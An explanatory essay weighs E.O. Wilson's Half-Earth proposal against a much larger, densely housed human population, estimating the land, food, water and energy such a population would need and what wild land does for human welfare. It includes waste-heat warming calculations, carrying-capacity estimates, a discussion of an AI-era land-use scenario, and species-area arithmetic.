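# Half the Earth Wild or Many More People: Which Better Serves Long-Run Human Welfare?

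## The two futures and what is being compared

Half-Earth is a proposal to set aside about half of the Earth's surface for nature. The American biologist Edward O. Wilson made it widely known with his 2016 book of that name. Its supporters mostly defend it as a way to prevent extinctions, but it also affects people, because hardly anyone farms, mines or builds on land that stays wild. The alternative considered here is to fit many more people on the planet. Philosophers who work on population ethics (the ranking of outcomes that contain different numbers of people) take seriously the idea that the world may be better with more lives in it, if those lives are good for the people who live them. The question is which of these two futures would do more for human welfare over the long run.

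In the first future, forest, tundra, savanna, desert and marsh cover half of the land in large connected blocks. Cities, farms, pasture, mines and timber plantations must fit into the other half. Some people live in the wild half and others visit it, but nobody clears it. In the second future, the dense engineered world, the population is several times today's, and people live in tall, closely packed cities. Reactors and solar plants supply the power, desalination plants supply much of the water, and much of the food comes from greenhouses, stacked indoor farms and fermentation tanks. Engineers do much of the work that ecosystems now do for nothing, such as cleaning water and holding back floods. There are parks and gardens, and perhaps some reserves, but no policy of keeping large areas wild.

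### From four conservation goals to "Half-Earth"

The figure of one half is older than Wilson's book. The earliest source that *Protecting Half the Planet and Transforming Human Systems Are Complementary Goals* (2021) cites for it is a 1992 work by the conservation biologist Reed Noss. In 1994, Noss and Allen Cooperrider set out four goals for conserving a region: represent every native type of ecosystem, keep viable populations of all native species, maintain ecological and evolutionary processes, and leave room for lineages to adapt as the environment changes. The target is then the amount of land these goals require, rather than a percentage that governments might accept. Estimates of that amount tended to be half the region or more.

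In 2012 thirteen conservationists wrote in an editorial in the journal *Conservation Biology*, which the writer Tony Hiss quotes in *E.O. Wilson's Vision for Protected and Interconnected Landscapes*: "Nature needs at least 50%, and it is time we said so." *Nature Needs Half*, by the Canadian conservationist Harvey Locke (2013), is the main statement of the campaign of that name and argues that conservation targets should rest on what nature needs. The WILD Foundation's *Nature has needs and so do humans* calls for protecting at least half of any given ecoregion, a large area with its own characteristic climate and species, in an interconnected network. This is more demanding than protecting half of the planet as a whole, which could consist largely of tundra, desert and northern forest that few people want, because it would include half of the fertile plains.

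After conversations with Wilson, Hiss (2014) named the idea "Half Earth" in *Can the World Really Set Aside Half of the Planet for Wildlife?*, meaning half for people and half for other species. Wilson used the name for a 2016 book that brought the idea to a much larger audience. Wilson's half includes sea as well as land, though the land is what people would otherwise live on and farm. The proposal's main scientific support is the relation between the area of a habitat and the number of species that can persist there, from which Wilson concluded that protecting half the Earth's surface would save 80 to 90 per cent of species.

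On the better reading, Wilson's proposal does not require people to leave the reserves, though governments might not let them stay. Wilson told the New York Times that he did not want "one hemisphere for humans and the other for the rest of life". In *Saving Half the Planet for Nature Isn't As Crazy As It Seems* (2016), he described to Worrall a series of steps, including naming more "national natural landmarks", an American designation that does not change who owns the land or forbid its use. According to a commentary in the environmental news outlet Mongabay, the proposal does not call for removing people who live in wild places, and its model is something like the management of World Heritage Sites. Short summaries of the book, however, often describe the reserves as empty of people. *Media coverage begins for a book*, in Physics Today, quotes publicity text about humans retreating to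 half of the landmass and "human-free zones" on the rest.

Under the looser reading, some land could count towards the half without being wild. In this comparison, wild land means land where ecosystems run with little human use, whether or not a law protects it. A few people can live on such land. But the owner of a landmark could plough it without breaking any rule of the kind Wilson described.

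### Five quantities

Arguments about crowding and wilderness tend to slide between quantities that can move separately:

- the reserve share, which is the fraction of the planet's land kept as wild land;
- the number of people alive at once;
- the density where they live, in people per square kilometre of town or settlement;
- consumption per person, meaning the food, energy, materials and space that each one uses;
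- the number of people who ever live, added up over the whole future.

The density at which people live can rise without population growth. On a made-up island of 100 square kilometres, 10,000 people are spread evenly, so the density is 100 per square kilometre. If they all move into a single town of 5 square kilometres, the density where they live rises twentyfold, to 2,000 per square kilometre, but the island's population is still 10,000.

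How much of the island can be wild depends on something else:

wild area = total area − town − (number of people × land needed to supply each person)

Suppose that a modest diet takes 0.2 hectares of farmland per person. The 10,000 people then need 20 square kilometres of farms, which leaves 75 that can be wild. If they switch to a diet that takes 0.5 hectares each, farms cover 50 square kilometres and only 45 can be wild, although neither the population nor the density has changed. If the population instead doubles within the same town and keeps the modest diet, farms cover 40 square kilometres and 55 can be wild, which is 10 more than when 10,000 people eat the diet that needs more land.

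A larger population at one time does not guarantee that more people will ever live, because the total also depends on how long the population lasts. If people live 80 years, a steady population of 10,000 has 125 births a year, or 100,000 over eight centuries. A population of 20,000 has twice as many births a year, but if it ruins the island's soil and ends after two centuries, only 50,000 people will have been born.

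Half-Earth fixes only one of the five, the reserve share, and its supporters disagree about the rest. Wilson thought the world was already overpopulated, but he accepted the projection of the time, that population would peak at 10 to 11 billion and then slowly decline, and he trusted new technology to shrink the space each person needs. *Protecting Half the Planet and Transforming Human Systems Are Complementary Goals* combines protecting half the planet with a much smaller population. It compares 9 to 10 billion people living at a middle-class standard with 2 to 4 billion, and recommends moving towards the lower end by voluntary means such as family planning and schooling for girls. These two versions of Half-Earth would be very different for people, so a verdict on one may not apply to the other. The dense engineered world fixes a large population and a high density. It leaves consumption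 per person open, and in principle the reserve share too, so it is not the exact opposite of Half-Earth.

### Human welfare and the zero level

Long-run human welfare means how well life goes for everyone alive today or in the future. It excludes the welfare of animals, wild or farmed, and any value a species or forest has apart from what it does for people, though that value is the main point for many supporters of Half-Earth. Income, health, scenery and scientific progress count so far as they improve people's lives.

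Welfare is how good a life is for the person who lives it. Philosophers disagree about what makes a life good in this sense. Some hold that only experiences matter, such as enjoyment and suffering. Others say that a life goes well when the person gets what he or she wants, and a third group believes that certain things, such as friendship and knowledge, are good for people whether or not they want them. These views differ on how wild land can benefit people. A man in Jakarta may hope that tigers survive, though he will never see one. If only experiences matter, their survival benefits him only through how he feels about it, and he would feel the same even if his belief that they had survived were false. If getting what he wants matters in itself, their survival makes him better off even if he never learns of it.

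Comparing populations of different sizes also requires a zero level of welfare. A life at zero is neither worth living nor worth avoiding for the person who lives it, because its good and bad balance. Lives above zero are worth living, and lives below it are bad enough that, for the person's own sake, it would have been better not to live them. The zero level is different from the poverty line, which marks a level of income, and people below the poverty line may have lives far above zero.

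Surveys do not settle how good a life must be to be worth living. A common question asks people to place their lives on a ladder from 0 to 10, where 0 is the worst possible life. That life is surely worth avoiding, so the neutral point, where a life is neither better nor worse than none, must be higher than 0, but how much higher is a matter of judgement. Two observers might agree on every fact about a very crowded city, including that life there would rate 4. If one puts the neutral point at 2 and the other at 5, the first will think each extra resident has a life worth living, while the second will think the same life worse than none. They will reach opposite conclusions about adding people to the city, even before considering whether total or average welfare matters.

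### Where the world stands in 2026

Protected areas covered 17.36 per cent of land and inland waters in August 2026, according to Protected Planet's *Discover the world's protected and conserved areas*, the global database to which governments, landowners and communities report. Adding "other effective area-based conservation measures", which are places outside formal reserves whose management still conserves wildlife, raises the share to 18.45 per cent. The combined share for the sea is about 10 per cent. Wilson gave the share of land as 15 per cent in 2016, so formal protected areas have gained two or three percentage points in a decade. At that pace they would need more than a century to cover half the land.

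The protected share is a poor measure of the reserve share because it overstates it in some places and understates it in others. Legal protection ranges from strict reserves to areas open to "sustainable use", and some of it has little effect in practice. The Mongabay commentator, who had volunteered at a World Heritage Site in Central America, saw how little the designation changed there. But plenty of wild land lies outside any reserve, and much of the northern forest and tundra of North America and Eurasia still has few roads.

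In December 2022 governments agreed under the Convention on Biological Diversity, the main treaty on the subject, to conserve at least 30 per cent of land and of sea by 2030, one of the 23 targets of the Kunming-Montreal Global Biodiversity Framework. Fifty-one countries and territories had already passed 30 per cent on land by 2024, according to Protected Planet, but the world as a whole is more than eleven percentage points short with four years left. The treaty's members reviewed their progress at a conference in Yerevan, Armenia, in October 2026. The Convention on Biological Diversity's *UN Biodiversity Conference charts Yerevan Pathway to accelerate global action for nature* (2026) reports that the world is off track on the 23 targets. In response the conference adopted the Yerevan Pathway, a list of priorities up to 2030 that includes reforming subsidies that harm nature and providing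 more money for developing countries. Nearly $2 billion in new funding was announced there.

About 8.3 billion people were alive in mid-2026, by the UN estimate in dpa-AFX's *Die Weltbevölkerung wächst* (2026). *World Population Prospects 2024* (2024), the latest full projection from the UN Department of Economic and Social Affairs (UN DESA), shows a peak of around 10.3 billion in the mid-2080s and 10.2 billion in 2100. It gives an 80 per cent chance that the peak will come within this century, up from about 30 per cent in the projections of a decade earlier. Global fertility in 2024 was 2.25 births per woman, just above the 2.1 or so at which each generation replaces itself. Most of the growth still to come is due to today's young population. UN DESA attributes 79 per cent of the increase up to 2054, some 1.4 billion people, to that age structure alone.

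The projection may well be too high. Aris (2026), in *Global fertility rates fall below the replacement rate for the first time*, reports on a paper by the economists Jesús Fernández-Villaverde and Patrick Norrick, who think that humanity has probably already dropped below replacement. They put the global replacement rate nearer 2.2, because more children die young in poor countries, and expect the population to peak at about 9 billion around 2056. They base this partly on 37 countries that recently recorded 9.3 per cent fewer births than the UN had projected. They also fitted a statistical model to 236 countries and found that the country-specific trend in fertility was falling in 219 of them and levelling off in none. This is only one paper, and an early peak depends on those declines continuing. But Geruso and Spears (2026), in *The Likelihood of Persistently Low Global Fertility*, give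 a different reason to expect a lower population, which is that where the number of children women have over their lifetimes has fallen low, it has not recovered.

The present course therefore leads to neither future. Even if the 2030 target were fully met, another 20 per cent of the planet's land would have to be protected to reach Half-Earth. The dense engineered world is even further away. If women everywhere went back to having about 2.6 children each, every generation would be roughly a fifth larger than the one before, and humanity would need about eight generations, more than two centuries, to quadruple.

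## How much land a very large population would need

Half-Earth and a much larger population conflict only if more people must mean less wild land. As on the made-up island, that depends on how much land each person uses, which for the whole planet is mainly for housing, food and energy. Timber, mines and roads would add to the total, but the first three uses are enough to test the premise. The Earth has about 149 million square kilometres of land, including ice. People use about half of it for farming, forestry, settlements and infrastructure, according to the ecologist Erle Ellis in *Nature for the People*, and most of the rest is too cold, dry, steep or remote to develop cheaply.

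Housing takes the least land when people live close together. Tomas Pueyo, who writes the newsletter Uncharted Territories, puts the density of urban Hong Kong at 40,000 people per square kilometre, or 25 square metres of ground each. Food takes far more. Popular Science's *How many people can the planet actually hold?* puts the land needed for today's average diet at 1.5 acres (about 6,100 square metres) per person, and most farmland is pasture for animals. In a passage that appears in Hot Air's *How many people can Earth support?* (2011), Edward Wilson estimated that the present 1.4 billion hectares of arable land would support about 10 billion vegetarians if they left little or nothing for livestock, which is 1,400 square metres each.

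For energy, Pueyo supposes solar panels in the Sahara, where each square metre receives about 2,200 kilowatt-hours of sunlight a year, and assumes that future panels will turn 30 per cent of it into electricity. One person's share of today's world energy use would then take 34 square metres of panels, and ten times that use would take about 330.

| Use | Square metres per person | Share of all land, 10 billion people | Share of all land, 100 billion people |
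|---|---|---|---|
| Housing, Hong Kong density | 25 | 0.2% | 2% |
| Housing, dense suburb (5,000 people per km²) | 200 | 1% | 13% |
| Food, today's average diet | 6,100 | 41% | 410% |
| Food, vegetarian, at Wilson's figure | 1,400 | 9% | 94% |
| Energy, today's use, desert panels | 34 | 0.2% | 2% |
| Energy, ten times today's use | 330 | 2% | 22% |

Most of the land a very large population needs would go to producing food. Ten billion vegetarians in dense cities could live on about a tenth of the land, while the same number eating today's average diet would need more than four times as much. *Theoretical Limits to Growth* (Goff 2025) describes a 2016 study by Peters and colleagues that found a similar effect in the United States. Without imports or exports, farmland in the 48 contiguous states could feed 402 million people on the present American diet and 807 million on a diet with dairy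 products but no meat. *Half the Earth?*, by the economist John Q (2021), likewise concludes that returning much land to the wild would require everyone to eat a largely plant-based diet.

The last column shows that a hundred billion people on today's diet would need four Earths. As vegetarians, they would need crops on nearly every square metre of land, including Antarctica. The dense engineered world could support that many people only if they produced food in some other way.

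### Pueyo's case for 100 billion

Pueyo argues that the Earth could hold 100 billion people without a fall in their quality of life. The Netherlands has about 545 people per square kilometre and ranks sixth in the world for happiness. If people filled the planet's 107 million square kilometres of habitable land and 20 million of barren land at Dutch density, there would be about 70 billion of them. The microscope maker Antoni van Leeuwenhoek made a similar calculation in 1679, using the lower density of Holland at the time, and got 13.4 billion. At Hong Kong's density, 100 billion people would fit into an area the size of Algeria, and Pueyo says that the other 98 per cent of the world could be left to nature. He expects a mixture of hundreds of very large cities, regions as densely populated as the Netherlands, and open country.

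In the Dutch picture there is hardly any wild land, because people have spread over all the habitable land and the deserts too. In the Algerian picture nearly all land could be wild, but the calculation covers only housing. Food for the 100 billion would have to come from somewhere in the other 98 per cent.

Pueyo's answer on food also starts with the Netherlands, the world's second-largest food exporter, which grows about 100 times as many tomatoes on a given area as Nigeria does. This shows what greenhouses can do for tomatoes, but it doesn't support his conclusion that a planet farmed like the Netherlands would have a food surplus. Exports are ranked by monetary value, and Dutch farmers raise many of their animals on imported feed, which would not be available to a whole planet. For staple foods he relies more on vertical farms, meat grown from cells, fish raised in tanks, and fertiliser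 spread on barren parts of the ocean.

Food production also depends on water, and in some estimates water limits population before land does. Reynolds (2014), in *On the planetary capacity to sustain human populations*, estimated that the Earth could feed up to 55 billion people if everyone ate only cereals, farmers everywhere matched the highest reported yields, and all crops were grown for food. Allowing for mixed diets with meat and drinks, and for crops such as cotton, lowered this to between 5.5 and 8 billion. After accounting for how much fresh water people can use and where it lies, Reynolds found it hard to justify a sustainable population much above 10 billion unless people shared water far more equally.

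Desalination would lift that limit at a price. Pueyo gives the present cost as $0.40 a tonne and says that most crops could be profitable on desalinated water if growers let none of it escape. Grain grown in open fields takes roughly 1,000 tonnes of water per tonne of grain, so desalinating all of it would cost about $400, more than a tonne of wheat usually sells for. Greenhouses that catch and reuse the vapour need much less water. A very large population would therefore have reason to grow its staples indoors, where the main cost is energy.

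### Growing staple food under lamps

A vertical farm grows crops on stacked shelves under electric light, so its output per square metre of ground depends mostly on the number of shelves. Pueyo names energy and labour as the only obstacles and expects energy to become ten times cheaper. He does not say how much electricity a full diet would take, but it can be roughly estimated.

A diet of 2,800 kilocalories a day, about the world average supply, contains some 1,200 kilowatt-hours of energy over a year. To grow it under lamps would take far more electricity than that. Good lamps turn perhaps 60 per cent of their electricity into light, plants can store about 6 per cent of that light under very good conditions, and people can eat about half of what the plant makes, so slightly under 2 per cent of the electricity ends up as food. At 2 per cent, a year's diet takes about 60,000 kilowatt-hours,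 more than two and a half times the energy the average person now uses for all purposes, and at 1 per cent it takes 120,000. Existing vertical farms therefore mostly sell lettuce and herbs, which are nearly all water and hold few calories, rather than wheat.

Growing food under lamps does save land. Desert panels could supply 60,000 kilowatt-hours from about 90 square metres, or 180 on the worse assumption, compared with 1,400 square metres of cropland for Wilson's vegetarian. Feeding all of today's 8.3 billion people this way would take nearly three times the world's present energy use, but the panels would cover half of one per cent of the land. For 100 billion people they would cover 6 to 12 per cent. So Pueyo is right that technology could break the link between population and farmland, but it would require far more energy, and his energy figures are the weakest part of his case.

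### Energy and waste heat

Pueyo assumes that each of the 100 billion people would use ten times as much energy as a person does today. World use would then rise about 120-fold, from 180,000 terawatt-hours a year to more than 21 million. Supplying all of it with solar power would mean covering about 33 million square kilometres with panels, which is over a fifth of the planet's land and much more than the 20 million square kilometres he counts as barren. "I can guarantee you this won't happen," he writes. He turns instead to nuclear power, for which he thinks there is enough uranium and thorium to last as long as the Sun.

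The difficulty with nuclear power at this scale is heat. Nearly all the energy that people use ends up as heat, whatever they use it for. Sunlight would have warmed the planet in any case, but a reactor releases heat that would otherwise have stayed locked in the fuel. The planet must then warm until it radiates the extra heat to space. Pueyo recognises this and puts the warming at about 1 °C, a figure he credits to the futurist Anders Sandberg, who confirmed it to him in person. The arithmetic gives a higher number:

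1. Energy use of 21.6 million terawatt-hours a year is a steady flow of about 2,460 terawatts.
2. Spread over the Earth's 510 million square kilometres, land and sea together, this is 4.8 watts per square metre.
3. Doubling the carbon dioxide in the air has a warming effect of 3.93 watts per square metre, according to Forster, Storelvmo and colleagues, in *The Earth's Energy Budget, Climate Feedbacks, and Climate Sensitivity*, a chapter of the 2021 report of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC).
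4. The same chapter estimates that the Earth sheds about 1.16 watts more per square metre for each degree that it warms. Dividing 4.8 by 1.16 gives 4.1 °C.

The IPCC chapter also gives a best estimate of 3 °C of warming for a doubling of carbon dioxide, with a likely range of 2.5 to 4 °C. Scaling that up gives 3.7 °C for Pueyo's world, with a likely range of about 3 to 5 °C. Even without the feedbacks that amplify warming, such as extra water vapour, the warming would be about 1.5 °C. One degree would be right if the 100 billion used a little over twice as much energy per person as people do now.

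Models built for this question give lower figures, though still above 1 °C. *Estimating global warming from anthropogenic heat emissions* (Steiglechner, 2018) put waste heat into three climate models, ranging from a single equation for the whole planet to a model with oceans and sea ice. Today's waste heat, about 0.034 watts per square metre, warmed the Earth by 0.010 to 0.016 °C, which is negligible beside the effect of greenhouse gases. A tenfold rise added 0.1 to 0.2 °C. If warming rises in proportion, 4.8 watts per square metre would add roughly 1.6 to 3.1 °C. These figures leave out the warming still to come as the oceans heat up, much of which would arrive within the three centuries that Pueyo allows for the population to reach 100 billion.

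Pueyo's calculation leaves out the heat that reactors discard. A typical reactor turns only about a third of its heat into electricity. If the 21.6 million terawatt-hours are electricity, as he treats them when he counts solar panels, the total heat is about three times that amount, or more than 14 watts per square metre. If people do not want the warming, he suggests injecting sulphur into the stratosphere or putting mirrors in space, but either would have to keep working for as long as the reactors ran.

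Solar panels avoid much of this, and Steiglechner finds that most renewable sources add little or no heat. Panels on bright desert are an exception. Sand reflects about a third of sunlight and a dark panel about a tenth, so the panel absorbs roughly an additional quarter of the incoming light. That is nearly as much energy as the electricity Pueyo expects it to deliver. The extra heat would be small on darker ground, but darker ground is usually forest, grassland or farmland.

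The heat would also be spread very unevenly. *Integrating anthropogenic heat flux with global climate models* gives a global average of 0.028 watts per square metre, but 0.39 over the continental United States and 0.68 over western Europe. In Pueyo's world each person accounts for nearly 25 kilowatts. If a city of 40,000 people per square kilometre used all of that energy within its limits, it would give off about 1,000 watts per square metre day and night, as much as the midday sun. Most of the energy would therefore have to be used elsewhere, on some of the land that the Algerian picture leaves empty.

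None of this makes 100 billion people impossible, because the heat depends directly on energy use and only indirectly on population. If each person used 11 kilowatts, about what a present-day American uses, the heat would amount to 2.2 watts per square metre and the eventual warming would be about 1.9 °C. But world energy use has been growing by 2.36 per cent a year, according to Steiglechner, and at that rate it would reach Pueyo's 120-fold increase in a little over two centuries even if the population never grew again.

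### Why estimates of the maximum differ so much

In 1964 the physicist John Fremlin estimated when waste heat would stop population growth, in a *New Scientist* article that Goff describes as somewhat whimsical. World population was then doubling every 37 years. Fremlin calculated that this could last 890 years, until there were 60 quadrillion people, or about 120 on every square metre of the planet, sea included. Their bodies, at 100 watts each, would then give off more heat than the Earth could shed, even if engineers had sealed the whole surface and pumped the heat outwards. Badescu and Cathcart repeated the exercise in 2006 with stricter limits on temperature and got 0.3 to 1.7 quadrillion people. Both estimates count only body heat and leave out machines and industry.

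Numbers like these are estimates of carrying capacity, the largest population that an environment can support without damaging its ability to keep doing so. The mathematical biologist Joel Cohen collected 65 of them for the 1995 book *How Many People Can the Earth Support?*. The Fields Institute's summary of a talk with the same title gives the range as fewer than 1 billion to more than 1,000 billion. Most authors were far from either end, and the median was 12 billion when Cohen used each author's highest figure and 7.7 billion with the lowest.

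The estimates differ mostly because each author chose to hold different things fixed. The usual method is to pick the resource that would run out first and divide its supply by the amount one person needs. Cohen objects, as Goff reports, that needs differ between people and do not simply grow in proportion to population, that supplies fluctuate, that resources depend on one another as food does on water, and that people respond to shortages by inventing things. An estimate therefore depends on assumptions about how people will choose to live.

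The Dutch agronomist C. T. de Wit's 1967 estimates show how much the land assumed per person can matter. He calculated that photosynthesis could supply enough food for at most 1,022 billion people. With 750 square metres per person set aside for living space and other non-farm uses, the limit fell to 146 billion, and with 1,500 square metres it fell to 79 billion. When farming is that productive, non-farm uses can take up most of the land. At 750 square metres each, 146 billion people would need nearly three-quarters of the planet's land for these uses alone. A very large population can coexist with wild land only if people accept much less space, closer to Hong Kong's 25 square metres each.

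Franck and colleagues (2011) estimated a maximum population of 282 billion if farmers used all suitable land in the most productive way, and 150 billion if the rainforests and boreal forests remained. Saving the forests would therefore cut the maximum by almost half but still leave room for 18 times today's population. These estimates do not account for fresh water, fertiliser or the energy for farming, so nobody would expect to reach them. Binder and colleagues (2020) estimated a maximum of 200 billion or more with existing technology, but left out the needs of any wild species that such a population might depend on.

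The lowest estimates have the opposite fault. Lianos and Pseiridis (2016) put the figure at 3.1 billion, close to the economist Partha Dasgupta's 3.3 billion. They started from the ecological footprint, which converts everything people consume into the area of land and sea needed to supply it, and asked how many people at the average income of the time could live within what the planet can regenerate. Goff points out that their method assumes technology will never again reduce the damage done at a given income. Most of the area by which the footprint exceeds the planet's capacity is also notional forest for absorbing carbon dioxide, which would shrink if people stopped burning fossil fuels. The science writer Julian Cribb, in *too many people*, takes the breach of seven of nine "planetary boundaries", limits that scientists have proposed for safe change to the Earth's systems, as evidence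 that humanity has already exceeded what the planet can carry. The breaches are a serious warning about present ways of producing things, but they don't show how many people the planet could support if production changed.

### Land sparing, land sharing and the rebound

Even if farmers could feed everyone from less land, the land they no longer needed would not automatically become wild. Conservationists distinguish land sparing, which means farming some land intensively so that the rest can be wild, from land sharing, which means keeping production and wildlife on the same land, with hedges, strips of prairie and lighter use of chemicals. Half-Earth is closer to sparing because its reserves are large blocks, and the dense engineered world could have wild land only through sparing.

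Ellis uses Iowa to illustrate a drawback of sharing farmland with wildlife. Turning 10 per cent of the land on farms there into linked strips of prairie brought disproportionately large benefits for wildlife, but farmers harvested less maize and soya. The shortfall has to be grown elsewhere, probably on poorer soil that takes more land to produce the same amount. Sharing may still be the better choice in regions where animals must cross farmland to reach one another. Two-thirds of the European Union's more than 120,000 protected areas are smaller than 100 hectares, and many species cannot survive in isolated areas that small.

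The main objection to land sparing is that higher yields may lead farmers to use more land. The economist William Stanley Jevons noticed a similar effect in 1865, when more efficient steam engines led Britain to burn more coal. Suppose a country farms 1,000 hectares at 4 tonnes a hectare and eats all 4,000 tonnes. If yields rise to 5 tonnes and people still eat 4,000 tonnes, 800 hectares are enough and 200 can go wild. But the price will fall, and if people respond by feeding grain to cattle and total demand climbs to 6,000 tonnes, farmers will need 1,200 hectares. If the country instead sells on a world market, the price may hardly change. Each hectare then earns a quarter more, and land that was not worth ploughing becomes worth it.

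The strength of this rebound depends on the crop. People do not eat much more bread when it gets cheaper, so better wheat yields tend to save land. The risk of rebound is greater with beef, soya and palm oil, because demand for them can grow a great deal and their buyers are spread over the world. The global record is fairly encouraging. Ellis reports that food production per person has risen in every decade since the 1960s, with no major increase in cropland since the 1970s, while the population roughly doubled. Higher yields did not shrink the world's cropland, but without them it would have had to grow enormously. Forests have also come back in richer countries and in China, but mostly on marginal land. The plains that would add most to a representative set of reserves are the last places farmers give up. Farmers can also plough spared land again when prices rise, unless a law or an owner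 prevents it.

### A world that is "99 per cent" preserve

*AI 2040: Plan A*, a July 2026 scenario from the AI Futures Project, takes land sparing almost as far as it can go. It is a proposal for how governments should handle advanced AI, which the group calls a recommendation rather than a prediction. In it, the United States and China agree to delay superintelligence until 2040, and robots do most of the work in the meantime.

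*The Conservation Ethic in AI 2040*, a post on the forum LessWrong, quotes and criticises a passage from a scenario in which the world has three kinds of territory by 2036. Industrial zones have huge mines and factories but no residents. "Arcologies" are tall complexes of homes and shops surrounded by nature. Everything else, "99% of the world", is historic and nature preserve. It includes Yosemite as well as Paris, San Francisco and New York, which look much as they did in 2025 but with more tourists. The 99 per cent is not equivalent to Half-Earth's reserve share, because it counts inhabited cities. It must also count farmland, unless all the food comes from the other 1 per cent, since the scheme has no category for farms. The scenario also doesn't show that many more people can live beside wild land, because its population hardly grows.

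It does illustrate how little land industry and dense housing need. One per cent of the Earth's land is about 1.5 million square kilometres, and everyone alive today could live at Hong Kong's density on a seventh of that. Solar panels to power lamps for growing all their food would take up another half of it. In the model, most of the robot economy also moves into space to protect the Earth. This might be necessary, since average wealth in the model rises about 200-fold, and if energy use on Earth rose in proportion, waste heat would reach about 8 watts per square metre.

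The LessWrong post discusses who would look after the preserves and why people would leave them. If people drift away because the jobs have gone, buildings will collapse and the paths in Yosemite will wash out, because their upkeep now depends on small budgets and volunteers. If governments plan the change, somebody must decide which places to clear and what to do about residents who refuse to go. If the market decides, the author expects the richest communities to preserve themselves at everyone else's expense. The author also doubts that AI could take over the management, since much of the knowledge about looking after particular places is local and unwritten.

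Some of these objections have partial answers. One reader of the post suggested that existing towns are "preserves" only in the sense that zoning rules would keep them from changing as fast as the new zones. In that case nobody would have to leave, but much of the 99 per cent would be no wilder than it is now. An interview with Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the scenario, suggests why people might move anyway (Rodriguez and Cox 2026). In the scenario, only 8 per cent of Americans have paid work by 2036–37, everyone receives a share of the robots' output as a dividend, and robots build good, cheap apartments. People without jobs to stay for might well move to a better flat. But which places emptied would depend on where people preferred to live, not on what would be best for wildlife.

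### When the conflict becomes real

With today's diets and farms, reserving half of the habitable land would already conflict with supporting the present population. It would leave about 53 million square kilometres for people. Feeding 8.3 billion people at 6,100 square metres each takes about 51 million, which leaves almost nothing for towns and timber, and the UN's projected peak of 10.3 billion people would need 63 million. If ice and desert counted towards the half, there would be room for about 12 billion people, but only if all the remaining land were as good as present farmland, which it is not.

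If people ate mainly plants, the existing 14 million square kilometres of cropland would feed 10 billion, and the conflict between feeding people and keeping land wild would ease except in regions where farmers have ploughed nearly everything. The conflict would return at some larger population. At present yields, 20 billion vegetarians would need twice as much cropland, and most of the added land would have worse soil than the land now in use. They would also need more water, which Reynolds thinks is already the tighter limit. Better yields could raise that population threshold, but not to 100 billion.

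If staple foods were grown under lamps, heat and the cost of energy, rather than land, would limit the population. A hundred billion people, each using as much energy as an American does, plus the energy for the lamps, would need about a sixth of the land for cities and solar panels, so half the planet could be wild. At the growth rate Pueyo imagines, with 2.5 children per woman, the population would reach 20 billion in about 120 years. Indoor staples would have to become affordable within that time for growth to continue without taking wild land.

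## What wild land does for human welfare

If a growing population took over wild land, people would lose the benefits that land provided. Wild land keeps species alive, its ecosystems supply services such as clean water, and some people value spending time in it. These benefits require different amounts of land in different places, so wild land could be very valuable to people even if they don't need half the planet to stay wild.

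### Species and the figure of one half

Wilson's figure for the species that Half-Earth would save comes from a formula that relates the number of species in a place to its size:

S = cA^z

S is the number of species and A is the area. The constant c depends on the region and the kind of plant or animal, and z, a number between 0 and 1, sets how quickly the count rises with area. To see what happens when a habitat shrinks, divide the formula for the remaining area by the formula for the original one. The constant c cancels out:

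share of species kept = (share of area kept)^z

Wilson takes z to be 0.25, so half the area keeps 0.5^0.25, or 84 per cent, of the species. The idea comes from the theory of island biogeography, which Wilson and the ecologist Robert MacArthur worked out in the 1960s to explain why large islands have more species than small ones. They later realized that it also applied to nature reserves.

The answer depends on z, which tends to be lower for patches within a continent than for true islands.

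| Share of area kept | Species kept, z = 0.15 | Species kept, z = 0.25 | Species kept, z = 0.35 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 71% | 56% | 45% |
| 30% | 83% | 74% | 66% |
| 50% | 90% | 84% | 78% |
| 75% | 96% | 93% | 90% |

The formula has no threshold at one half. With z at 0.25, going from 30 to 50 per cent of the area saves another 10 per cent of species, and going from 50 to 70 saves 7 per cent more. Yet the prologue to *Half-Earth* (Wilson 2024), which Wilson's foundation put online years after the book came out, places the start of a "safe zone" at one half. Wilson explained the choice more frankly in *A Conversation With E.O. Wilson* (Mark 2019). He asked himself what share of species to fight for, thought 80 or 85 per cent "sounds pretty good", and then worked out how much land that would take. He also liked half because it is easy to remember, and he argues in the prologue that people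 prefer a goal they can reach to an endless process. Half may be a good campaign goal, but someone content to save three-quarters of species could use the same formula to defend protecting 30 per cent of the area.

The formula is also a rough guide to extinctions. It assumes that no species survive outside the reserves, which overstates losses wherever some live on farms or in towns. It also ignores the order in which people clear the land. Takashina and Kusumoto (2026), in *Species Extinction Curves Under Emergent Spatiotemporal Land‐Use Processes*, simulated clearing on a map of species' ranges. Suppose a beetle lives only in one valley. One method counts it as lost once farmers clear any of the valley, and another only once they clear all of it. The truth usually lies between the two, and the beetle may take decades to die out. By the second method, clearing that started at many scattered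 points in the simulation caused fewer extinctions at first than clearing that spread from one place, but a sharper rise later. Protecting land early prevented considerably more extinctions than protecting it later.

The location of the reserves can matter more than their total area. Pimm, Jenkins and Li (2018), in *How to protect half of Earth to ensure it protects sufficient biodiversity*, found that just over a third of the Earth's land, chosen to capture the most species, would contain the entire ranges of 85 per cent of plant species. The better-known groups of vertebrates show a similar pattern. Governments, however, prefer to protect remote, cold or dry places, which hold few species. Reserves covering Antarctica, Greenland and the Sahara would include about a sixth of the world's land but protect very few species. Pimm and colleagues conclude that protecting large areas just to reach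 half "might achieve little for biodiversity".

Later work supports this. *Continental‐wide prioritization of protected areas to address global and habitat‐specific goals* used a computer search to pick the best 30 per cent of Europe's land for 435 species of breeding birds. That land held 63 per cent of the birds' populations and 49 per cent of their ranges, where 30 per cent picked at random would hold about 30 per cent of each. The benefit also depends on how well protection works. According to *Role of protected areas in mitigating range loss and local extinctions*, places that governments had protected continuously since the 1970s lost 10.3 per cent of their mammal species on average, against 20.7 per cent in places they never protected. Mammals are therefore safer on protected land but still disappear from some of it, whereas calculations with the species-area formula assume that protected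 land is safe.

The Netherlands, Pueyo's model for a crowded planet, uses nearly all its land intensively, which leaves wild plants little of the habitat that most of them prefer. *Importance of natural land cover for plant species' conservation* (Pan, Moens and colleagues, 2021) used more than 4 million plant records to map 1,122 native species there. About three-quarters of them preferred square kilometres with more than half natural cover, but such squares make up only 15.6 per cent of the country.

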